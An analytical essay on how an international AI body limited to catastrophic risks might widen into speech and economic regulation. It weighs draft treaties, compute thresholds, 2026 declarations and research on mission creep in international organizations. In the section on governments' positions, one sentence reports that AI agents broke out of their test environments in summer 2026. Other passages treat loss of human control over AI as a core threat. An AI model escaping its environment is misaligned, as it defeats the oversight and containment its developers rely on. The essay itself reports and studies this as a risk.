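# How an International AI Body Limited to Catastrophic Risks Could Drift into Regulating Speech and Markets

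## What a catastrophe-only AI body would be, and what counts as drift

A catastrophe-only AI body is a proposed international organization whose founding text would limit it to AI risks of mass death, destruction on a comparable scale, or the loss of human control over AI systems. Supporters usually point to older institutions that deal with a single global danger, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the chemical weapons organization, draws the comparison with nuclear weapons and infectious disease.

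No such body exists as of December 2026, so any judgement about how one would behave is an inference from draft texts and the history of other organizations.

Much of the dispute is about what the body would do after it is founded. Critics expect it to expand beyond catastrophic risks, and they especially fear that it would move into content regulation and economic regulation. Content regulation means rules on what AI systems or their users may say, show or spread. Economic regulation means rules on prices, output, market entry, mergers, trade, or the sharing of profits and access.

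### Why so narrow a task

The argument for a narrow AI body is that more states will join if they give up less by joining. A government that accepts an international body's decisions loses some control over its own affairs, which scholars of international law call a sovereignty cost. That loss is small if the body deals only with dangers like engineered pandemics, which almost every government already wants to prevent. Governments disagree deeply about speech and markets, so a body with power over those would sooner or later overrule each member on something it cares about. Wide membership matters because a body that polices a worldwide technology needs nearly all the states that build it.

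The record supports this only weakly. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 states, including the United States, India and Britain, signed a ministerial statement that, according to the UK government, recognised the severe risk of AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. Nine months later, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. But a new American president had taken office in between, and the Seoul statement also covered innovation and inclusion. China is not among the Seoul signatories but signed the Paris statement. Some states may want a wide agenda because it promises access to the technology as well as protection from it.

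The argument also depends on the limit lasting. If a government expects a narrow body to take on more issues, it will decide whether to join based on that broader role, so the prospect of drift can keep states out before any drift happens.

### What the body would do

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals researchers and campaigners have published since 2023. Most begin with a threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer training a model comes under supervision. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one elementary calculation. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. Domestic rules have set thresholds at the top of that range or above it. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023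 executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶.

These lines are far apart. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, performs 10²¹ operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. One such chip could therefore take a developer over Miotti and Wasil's line in less than two weeks, while crossing PauseAI's line in the same time would take ten thousand of them. The threshold determines whether the body supervises a handful of companies or much of the software industry, and it cannot stay fixed, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Miotti and Wasil would have member states review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers want a review every couple of months.

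Evaluators would test models above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and in many proposals the developer's permission to continue depends on the result. The lists of abilities typically include offensive hacking and weapons acquisition, but also persuasion, manipulation and political strategy, which are much closer to speech. Test results are also hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A high score does not prove danger either, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Someone therefore has to judge what the results mean, and proposals differ on who carries the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, which would give the body much more power to refuse permission.

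The body would count chips to find out who has crossed a threshold. Researchers favour compute as a target because, in a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote, it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Few companies make advanced chips, so an inspector could in principle record who bought them, where they are and how much calculation each training run used. Inspectors would then check what states and companies had declared against these records and what they found on visits to data centres. The body would end up holding valuable compute data, meaning the records of chips and training runs, and valuable evaluation data, meaning the test results and internal documents that developers hand over.

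The body's remaining task is responding to emergencies. Some proposals would only have it call states together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. Other proposals would have the body build AI itself. Miotti and Wasil propose allowing only a multinational consortium to develop AI above 10²⁴ operations, which is a very large economic power for a safety proposal to include.

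Scholefield and colleagues leave labour markets, the environment and global inequality out of their review, saying that the proposals do not directly apply to them. Other campaigns cover a wider range of risks. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, lists widespread disinformation and mass unemployment alongside engineered pandemics. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, address the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, political misinformation and data centres' water use in a single declaration. A body that governments founded on either list would not be limited to catastrophic risks, so it could not drift from that limit.

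### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments came closest to asking for a new body in September 2026, after a summer when AI agents broke out of their test environments. On 21 September the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and by the president of the European Commission. By the next day the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

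The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The strongest models come from American companies and the best open-weight ones from Chinese companies. A body without those two countries would therefore have few frontier developers to test and little ability to check their chips.

The signatories did not promise a narrow body either. They wrote of serious risks to "safety and security", never mentioned mass death, and wanted oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Access is an economic matter, so an institution that grew out of this call could have economic questions in its mandate from the first day.

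Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a softer declaration in Paris. According to the Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on loss of control and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They created no organization and recognized only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain may try for more. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20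 presidency.

The US government has chosen self-regulation at home. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirement, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

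Trump was blunter abroad when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, then rejected regulation in a sentence that news outlets reported differently. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, has "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". "Globalist" would single out international rules, whereas "robust" covers strong rules of any origin and might leave room for a light international arrangement. On either wording, a body with power to halt American training runs looks unachievable for now.

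The same government is nevertheless reaching two-party understandings with Beijing, which need no secretariat or votes. In September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that, on the day of Trump's speech, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

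In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which regulates anyone. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure them, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that states could strengthen them only at a review in 2027 or 2028. In the same article, Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross national and regional boundaries, such as monitoring AI incidents. That would keep the UN's task small without limiting it to catastrophes, since many cross-border incidents kill no one.

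### What counts as drift

Drift, or mission creep, happens when a body acts on matters its founding members did not agree to give it. Acting here means making rules, inspecting, penalising, or issuing formal standards that members come under pressure to follow. A standard on how many workers a company may replace with AI would be drift, but a director's speech about unemployment would not.

Applying an old rule to a new fact is not drift. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears on the treaty's lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, no list included it, but the attack was plainly a use of chemical weapons, the harm the treaty was written to prevent. Member states added Novichok agents to the lists the following year. Similarly, an AI body with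 a mandate to prevent engineered pandemics would not drift if it tested a kind of model that nobody had imagined at its founding, so long as it tested for that danger.

The other is an amendment that every bound state has ratified. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer. In 2016, in Kigali, its members agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. The amendment extended the treaty from one environmental problem to another, but it binds only the states that ratify it, so no state lost control over a matter without agreeing to.

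Whether an amendment counts as drift depends on how it is adopted. At the IAEA, an amendment to the founding statute takes effect for all members once two thirds of them have accepted it, and a state that objects can only submit or leave. Objecting states agreed to this procedure in advance, but that is much less than agreeing to each subject it might bring in. A new subject added this way therefore counts as drift for the states that refused it.

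### Five routes and a common yardstick

A catastrophe-only body might come to regulate speech or markets in five ways. Officials or member states could read "catastrophic" so broadly that it includes disinformation or mass unemployment. Competition or trade authorities could obtain test results and chip records that the body gathered for safety, and use them for their own purposes. The limits on AI development might themselves be economic regulation, since a cap on training restricts output and market entry whatever its purpose. States that join later could have other priorities and outvote the founders. Finally, governments could expand the body's powers in the alarm after a crisis, then leave them in place once the alarm had passed.

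The same five questions apply to each route. Who must act for the widening to happen? A change is easiest when officials can make it alone, harder when it needs member states, and hardest when it needs parliaments. What vote does it need, and can an outvoted state escape the result? What is the closest precedent in an organization with similar powers, not just a similar subject? What, if anything, stopped the widening there, such as a court, a veto, a shortage of money, or a large member's threat to leave? Did anyone reverse it? A power that members later took back did less damage to the original bargain than one that outlasted the people who objected to it.

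## Three views: refuse the body, keep it narrow, or let it widen

Most people who have taken a side on an AI body limited to catastrophic risks hold one of three positions. Some oppose creating it, some would create it and keep it within that limit, and others want it to deal with wider harms, either from the start or in stages.

Those who want a narrow body and those who want a wider one can differ over a single risk. At a UN Security Council high-level meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, Amodei named two major risks, misuse (for example to develop biological weapons) and loss of control, and asked for narrow agreements that every country could support. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named the same two risks and added concentration of power, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier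 AI* (2026). A body with a mandate over concentration of power would have to judge how much of the technology one company or government may hold, and competition authorities already consider a version of that question.

### Refusing the body

The Trump administration is the most powerful proponent of this view, as the president's speech in Shenzhen made clear, but the fullest arguments come from writers outside government. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue against binding agreements in general. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (Inserra 2024), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, is mostly about American and European law, but much of its reasoning also applies to an international body.

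McBride and Thierer first ask who would decide what "safe" or "fair" means. They cite research in which people within a single country disagreed about what a well-aligned AI model looks like, so they see little hope of worldwide agreement. They also argue that limiting what AI systems can do limits, directly or indirectly, what people can say and learn with them. In this area, the First Amendment protects Americans from their own government, but McBride and Thierer fear that other countries would press the United States to give up part of that protection for the sake of a treaty.

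They were writing mainly about broad instruments, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They accept that treaties on nuclear and similar weapons had a clear goal, and that compliance could be checked because the materials were scarce and bulky. A body limited to preventing mass death would have a clearer goal than one responsible for fairness. But somebody would still have to decide what counted as a catastrophe, and an argument over a Californian bill illustrates the worry.

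The bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on developers of the largest models to prevent "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. During the debate, one critic imagined Newsom seeing a false image made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and calling the attorney general to have Grok shut down. In this scenario, the attorney general replies that the law covers only catastrophes, and Newsom answers that nothing is more catastrophic than a threat to the nation's future.

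The bill's supporters replied that it defined critical harm by such things as weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and that no court would stretch those words to cover a picture. The critic pointed to a further clause on other grave harms to public safety, then made the more modest prediction that the state board created by the bill would publish guidance on best practice, the guidance would mention misinformation, and companies would make their models more cautious without a court ruling. Supporters called this a much weaker claim. It is a weaker legal claim, but it describes the more likely danger from an international body, since most such bodies issue guidance far more often than orders.

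Inserra offers some evidence that companies respond to non-binding texts. In its safety work on its Gemini models, Google cited as an authority the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. Officials could also point to an existing link between falsehood and catastrophe. Inserra notes that the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report*, which drew on 1,490 experts, ranked AI-powered misinformation and disinformation as the most severe threat to the world over the following two years.

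Commentators such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball warned during the Californian debate that regulators, once they exist, look for more things to regulate. Inserra adds that large companies can also gain from regulation because they can afford compliance costs that a new competitor cannot. The firms best placed to resist a regulator's growth may therefore support it. His main example of official ambition is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered doomsday scenarios, crime, lost jobs, dominant firms and discrimination, and called on agencies including the Federal Trade Commission to extend their authority. The order is good evidence of how many subjects politicians attach to AI, but it doesn't show that a narrow mandate grows, because Biden made it broad from the start.

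Finally, the critics expect leaving to become harder over time, because companies build their products around the rules in force. Inserra thinks the "Brussels effect", in which American firms design for EU law so they can sell in Europe, is probably already narrowing Americans' choice of AI products. Companies could likewise keep following an international body's standards after their government left it. Some groups would also have an interest in keeping the limits, and Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that an actor might spend resources to keep an agreement in place even after AI development had become safe. Finke also surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty.

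Powerful states still leave treaties. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had no end date. The consequences of leaving would probably deter the United States less than they would a middle-sized country whose companies need access to the other members' markets.

McBride and Thierer would let governments talk about AI safety but would accept no binding limits. They expect authoritarian states to cheat, and they think inspectors would need access to models, data and code that companies and governments are very unlikely to grant. They also wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If that is right and the danger is small, even a modest chance of drift is reason enough to refuse the body. For anyone who thinks the danger is large, the case for refusing the body needs an estimate of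 how likely drift is and how much harm it would do.

### Keeping it narrow

People who draft treaties on catastrophic AI risk answer that good drafting can keep a body to its task. The most detailed attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be a catastrophe for humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

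The draft treaty has a very narrow purpose. Each party promises not to build artificial superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the rules limit the amount of computation used. The parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

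DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum, so the limits would constrain developers immediately. The treaty's technical staff could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Under the treaty, a developer who broke the limits without an exception would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever the model was for. Members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the facility.

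Limits on computation would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection (16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6). The draft therefore also restricts research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restricted areas include training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips, and methods that would greatly raise the general abilities of AI systems. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted.

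The treaty bars governments from carrying out, assisting or sharing prohibited research. A variant of it, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lists teaching and publishing among the forbidden kinds of help. Even a treaty aimed only at extinction would therefore restrict some speech by researchers, if not by chatbots. One of MIRI's precedents is the American "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created. The notes to the variant describe a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment. The research limits would not be drift, since the founding members would have agreed to them, but the body would have a division from the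 start that decides which ideas people may publish.

The main protection against drift is the voting rule. An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its initial members are the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any proposal from the technical staff. The head of the staff may change a limit alone when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A rule against political falsehoods would need the consent of both countries, which disagree widely about what counts as a political falsehood.

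The same rule offers much less to the other parties. They may recommend amendments, but an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees to it, without their ratification. If the two governments found a common interest in keeping other countries' AI companies small and amended the treaty to do so, a third country could not vote against the change. It could leave, but only after twelve months' notice, during which it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making machines. The change would be drift for that country, even though the treaty permitted it.

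The variant has the opposite strengths. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and it decides most matters by simple majority with no veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change a training limit or which research is forbidden. But the treaty's purpose can change only if no party objects. The United States could therefore be outvoted on definitions but not on purpose. Under the two-power version, it could not be outvoted on either, and countries outside the Council would have no vote on them.

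Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and end the American lead. It would also open some paths to authoritarian abuse, since it centralizes AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave control of it with perhaps one to ten people. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude tools such as spellcheckers. They also acknowledge the critics' fear, warning that overzealous actors could impose "misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little-to-no benefit".

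The draft guards least against a widening mandate in its plan for ending the limits. Scher and colleagues want the limits to last until development is safe, possibly for decades, and suggest that world leaders may also wish to require progress on unemployment and concentration of power before lifting them. They also note that people who do not fear an AI takeover might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment. Both ideas would help win support, but they would also allow a treaty justified by the risk of extinction to stay in force because of jobs. Finke sees a related difficulty in letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limits, since experts and governments might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for developing AI safely.

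Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, with no outright ban. It would require audits of models above a computing threshold. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures if they saw fit. An international institution might carry out inspections, but states would have to enforce any pause the institutes called for. That would leave few international officials with a career interest in expansion.

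The proposal's list of risks is much looser than MIRI's. Auditors would have to be satisfied about loss of control, "other malfunction risks" and malicious use, and Scholefield and colleagues count bias as a malfunction and the generation of fake content as a malicious use. An institute could therefore halt a large model over biased answers or convincing fakes without going beyond the text. There would be less basis for economic regulation, because the proposal leaves out labour markets and inequality.

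One reply drafters have to the story of the angry governor is that a number is harder to stretch than a word. An official can't stretch a threshold of 10²⁴ operations to cover a false post. Such a threshold works well for deciding whose models the body may examine, but it doesn't settle what the examiners may object to, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty illustrates. The threshold also has to change as technology improves, so somebody must have the power to change it.

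The other reply is that states will look after their own interests. Finke assumes that no signatory could remotely shut down another's AI industry, which would leave reputation as the main reason to comply. Members would then ignore or abandon a body that strayed too far into their affairs. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, while MIRI's draft sets twelve months.

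This reply involves a trade-off. If leaving is easy, members can restrain the body by threatening to leave, but a member can also leave in order to race ahead of the others. MIRI would make a departing country give up its chips, which guards against a race but also removes most of the threat that would restrain the body.

### Letting it widen

Advocates of a wider body argue that other harms can be catastrophic too. Besides disinformation and mass unemployment, the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists large-scale manipulation of people, including children, and systematic human rights violations. Its signatories want red lines against "universally unacceptable risks", a test that depends on agreement among governments and sets no minimum number of deaths.

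A proposal can cite a wide range of dangers and still make a specific demand. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It opens with the possibility that AI could escape human control, then immediately adds that this is not the only risk and raises manipulation and human rights.

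Scher and colleagues grant much of this. The large-scale risks they describe include economies destabilized by rapid automation, and surveillance and propaganda that concentrate extreme power in a few hands. They accept that these could be unprecedented catastrophes, but distinguish them from extinction because humanity could probably survive them. So the disagreement is mainly about whether an international body should reserve its powers for harms that nobody can undo, and less about how bad mass unemployment or a collapse of democracy would be.

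The Red Lines test is harder to pass than its accompanying list suggests. Almost every government would find an engineered pandemic unacceptable, but governments disagree about which statements are disinformation, and some produce a great deal of it. They also disagree about how many lost jobs are too many and whether a treaty is the remedy. A strict reading of the test would probably exclude both disinformation and job losses, while a loose reading would let a majority of governments decide for the rest.

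Advocates of a wider body also argue that more countries would join it. Most countries train no frontier models. A body that dealt only with training runs would ask them to accept inspections and controls on chips, and would offer them nothing on lost jobs or their lack of access to the technology. The leaders of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan were among those who signed the call for control that the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published in September. The text includes a request that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. That request may be the most attractive part for a government with no AI industry.

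Research on treaties lends this some support. Scholefield and colleagues cite work by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Of the incentives that researchers have proposed for an AI treaty, Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of benefits the most promising. Robert Trager and colleagues, for instance, propose that an international organization certify countries and that certified countries be required to restrict trade in AI products with the others. Such measures might attract the members the body needs, but they are also economic regulation on a large scale. The usual argument for a narrow body is that narrowness attracts members, but these incentives would attract them through subjects that a narrow body would leave out.

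Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could get nearly every country to join by using its influence, offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions where those failed. They may be right, but countries that joined on those terms might not have wanted the body as it stood, and they would have good reason to press for changes once inside.

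A framework convention is a treaty designed to allow such changes. Governments first agree on an objective, some principles and a standing conference, and leave the exact obligations to later agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention, for example, has the objective of stabilizing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and its conference of the parties adopts the protocols. A government can accept the general treaty and stay out of a protocol, as the United States did when it declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol.

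According to Scholefield and colleagues, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend this design for AI partly because separate treaties for each problem could fragment the law. It would also let governments be precise where they agree and general where they do not. One treaty could cover safety, research, standards and the sharing of benefits. Villalobos and Maas recognize that the result might be too broad, and advise governments to list the possible protocols at the outset with a timetable for negotiating them. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have listed nine possible protocols, which cover the sharing of AI's benefits, its global risks, and legitimate ways of making decisions about advanced AI.

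A list like that addresses one complaint about drift, because members can see which subjects may come up, and a state that ratifies a protocol on labour markets has agreed to it. But the protocols would probably share a secretariat and a budget, so officials who had finished with one subject could start on the next. A state that refused a protocol might also come under pressure from partners that had accepted it. Opponents are unlikely to find the design reassuring, since the Council of Europe convention that McBride and Thierer criticize is itself a framework convention.

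Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick would spread the work over many overlapping institutions, with different states joining different ones. According to Scholefield and colleagues, researchers favour this approach mainly because they doubt that governments can agree on a new treaty or institution soon. It would also reduce the risk of drift, because labour ministers who already have somewhere to discuss AI and jobs have less reason to bring the subject to a safety body.

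### Where the three sides part

Some of the disagreement is about facts. The opponents assume that bodies with narrow mandates expand them, and the drafters trust voting rules to prevent this, but neither side offers a count of how often such expansion has happened. The dispute over SB 1047 centered on whether a word like "catastrophic" can keep its meaning when officials and courts apply it.

Even a narrow body would need powers that raise other questions. MIRI's draft requires the technical staff to pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so those governments' competition and trade officials could get the information too. If a cap on training is itself economic regulation, MIRI's ban would regulate the economy from the first day, without any drift.

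Advocates of a wider body also want many members with a real say, while MIRI's drafters prefer to keep the number of deciding states small. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the Council, and each new member would bring its own priorities and its own veto. MIRI also suggests that a crisis or near miss could create the political will that its treaty now lacks, in which case the body might start with emergency powers.

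## How often narrow international bodies widen

Neither side has a count of how often international organizations take on new subjects. Political scientists have tried to measure this and explain why it happens, but none of them has studied an organization with the mix of powers proposed for AI.

One explanation for widening is that officials drive it. The economist Roland Vaubel argued that the staff of international organizations, like other bureaucrats, want bigger budgets and more influence, and that voters are too far away to restrain them. The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put less weight on self-interest. They argue that people regard officials as impartial experts, which gives them authority, and that officials use this authority, often sincerely, to define new problems as their own. If either account is right, most organizations with a capable staff should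 widen regardless of what their members want, and fastest when the original work runs short.

The other explanation is that the strongest members drive the widening. A government that dominates an organization may find it easier to give the existing staff another task than to found a new body. If so, organizations would widen only into subjects that a leading member favours, and pull back when that member loses interest.

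The right safeguards depend on whether officials or governments are pushing the body to widen its work. Founders can restrain ambitious officials with a fixed budget and a precise mandate, but these won't help much against governments that set the budget and can rewrite the mandate.

### What researchers have counted

According to *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu 2026), an organization's officials usually start its expansion into new subjects but follow its strongest member on the direction. Liu used a language model to estimate how much of the work described in 630,500 job advertisements, published by 234 organizations between 2007 and 2024, concerned each of 27 subjects. Liu then looked at what changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and after the climate negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement in 2015. Liu treated the member with the largest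 economy as each organization's lead state and judged, mostly from its speeches at the UN General Assembly, whether it had begun to give the relevant subject more priority.

Organizations from outside the field moved in where the lead state had raised the issue's priority. The telecommunications and AI share of their advertised work rose by 23.7 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, compared with organizations far removed from the subject. The climate share rose by about 14 points within a year. Liu found no significant change where the lead state had not raised its priority. The effect also ran in reverse. In the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the climate share fell by 26 points at development organizations in which the United States was the largest economy. Across all American-led organizations, the fall was about 9 points and not statistically significant.

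Officials do seem to take on new work before anyone tells them to. In 90 organizations, government donations reserved for climate work did not predict more climate work the following year. Former senior officials of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told Liu that the fund's leaders "need to look for other things to do" when there is no crisis.

The AI figure is less reliable than it looks. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because AI alone accounted for well under 1% of the advertised work. Although the United States and China had both mentioned AI in their speeches, Liu classed them as states that had not raised their priority, because neither was seeking broad international rules. That is a reasonable judgement, but it put every American-led organization in the group that was not expected to widen.

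Job advertisements also show what staff will work on, but little about what an organization may order a state to do. A development bank that hires climate advisers has not necessarily begun making rules or inspecting anyone. Staff time can also be a misleading measure of drift. Only about 60% of the advertised work at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concerns energy, and much of the rest concerns health, the environment and agriculture, but its founding statute already included using atomic energy for "health and prosperity". A newer activity came after the attacks of September 2001, when the IAEA's members approved a programme to protect nuclear material from terrorists and paid for it largely through voluntary contributions.

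Liu's work suggests that officials at a future AI body would follow the interests of whichever government mattered most to them. A body led jointly by the United States and China might widen less, since Liu found that organizations moved into AI more where one state outweighed the other leading members. But Liu assigned each organization a single lead state, so the data cannot show how officials behave when they must please two rival governments.

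In *Global Governance Unbound?*, Carnegie, Clark and Chung (2024) used software to group the contents of 3,571 IMF staff papers from 2004 to 2018 by subject. The number of subjects rose steadily from 2016, and papers on climate change and gender inequality became more common. The total amount of text stayed about the same, so the new subjects probably took space from the IMF's traditional ones.

Carnegie and colleagues then checked whether lending had changed too, using data on 106 countries from 2000 to 2019. Countries where gender inequality was getting worse were more likely to receive a loan before 2015 and less likely afterwards. Going from a clear improvement to an equally clear deterioration raised the predicted chance of a loan by 23 percentage points in the earlier period and lowered it by 12 points in the later one. They take this as a sign that the new research priorities had reached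 lending decisions. They may be right, but the IMF had no policy of rewarding inequality, so in the earlier period the index was probably picking up something else about countries in trouble, and it might still have been doing so after 2015.

The two studies disagree about whether widening lasts. Carnegie and colleagues expect it to last because staff with new expertise and countries that benefit will defend it, whereas Liu found a sharp contraction within a year. Part of the difference is that Liu counted new job advertisements, which managers can stop at once while existing staff stay in their posts. The number of IMF papers on climate change also kept rising in 2017 and 2018, under an American president who opposed climate policy. Research seems harder for a hostile member to stop than hiring.

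The IMF and the development banks deal with whole economies, where almost any subject can be made to seem relevant. A catastrophe-only AI body would have more in common with organizations that governments set up for a single task. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) distinguish between task-specific and general-purpose organizations in *The Basic Set-Up*, using data on 76 organizations from 1950 to 2010. They argue in the *Online appendix to "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) that a sense of community among the members makes it easier for a body to add subjects. Members that trust each other can leave a treaty open instead of spelling out the task, as strangers do. An AI body that depended on American and Chinese consent would have very little sense of community.

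The measure relies on treaties and other official texts, so it can miss what staff do. By that measure, the World Health Organization (WHO) has had almost the same remit for decades, although it now campaigns for climate finance. Official texts are still a better guide to legal powers than job advertisements are.

The nearest thing to a base rate comes from Debre and Dijkstra (2021), *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, which examined what 75 of the organizations in the same data set did between March and June 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. It found that 22 did nothing or only issued statements, 35 kept to their existing tasks or methods, and 18 (24%) took on new tasks or created new instruments. The 24% overstates the widening because it includes organizations such as the IMF that created new instruments for the work they already did. General-purpose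 organizations were more likely to expand than task-specific ones.

Organizations with large staffs were more likely to expand, a less comforting finding for an AI body, which would need a large staff to inspect data centres and test models. Four months is also too short a period for slow drift over decades to show up.

In *Discovering cooperation*, Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022) studied 41 regional organizations from 1950 to 2019. They measured how much authority members had handed to independent bodies such as secretariats and courts, not how many subjects the organizations covered. In the 20 organizations they could follow from 1975, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Six of the 41 never changed. Formal reductions occurred in 22 of 1,888 yearly observations, or about 1%.

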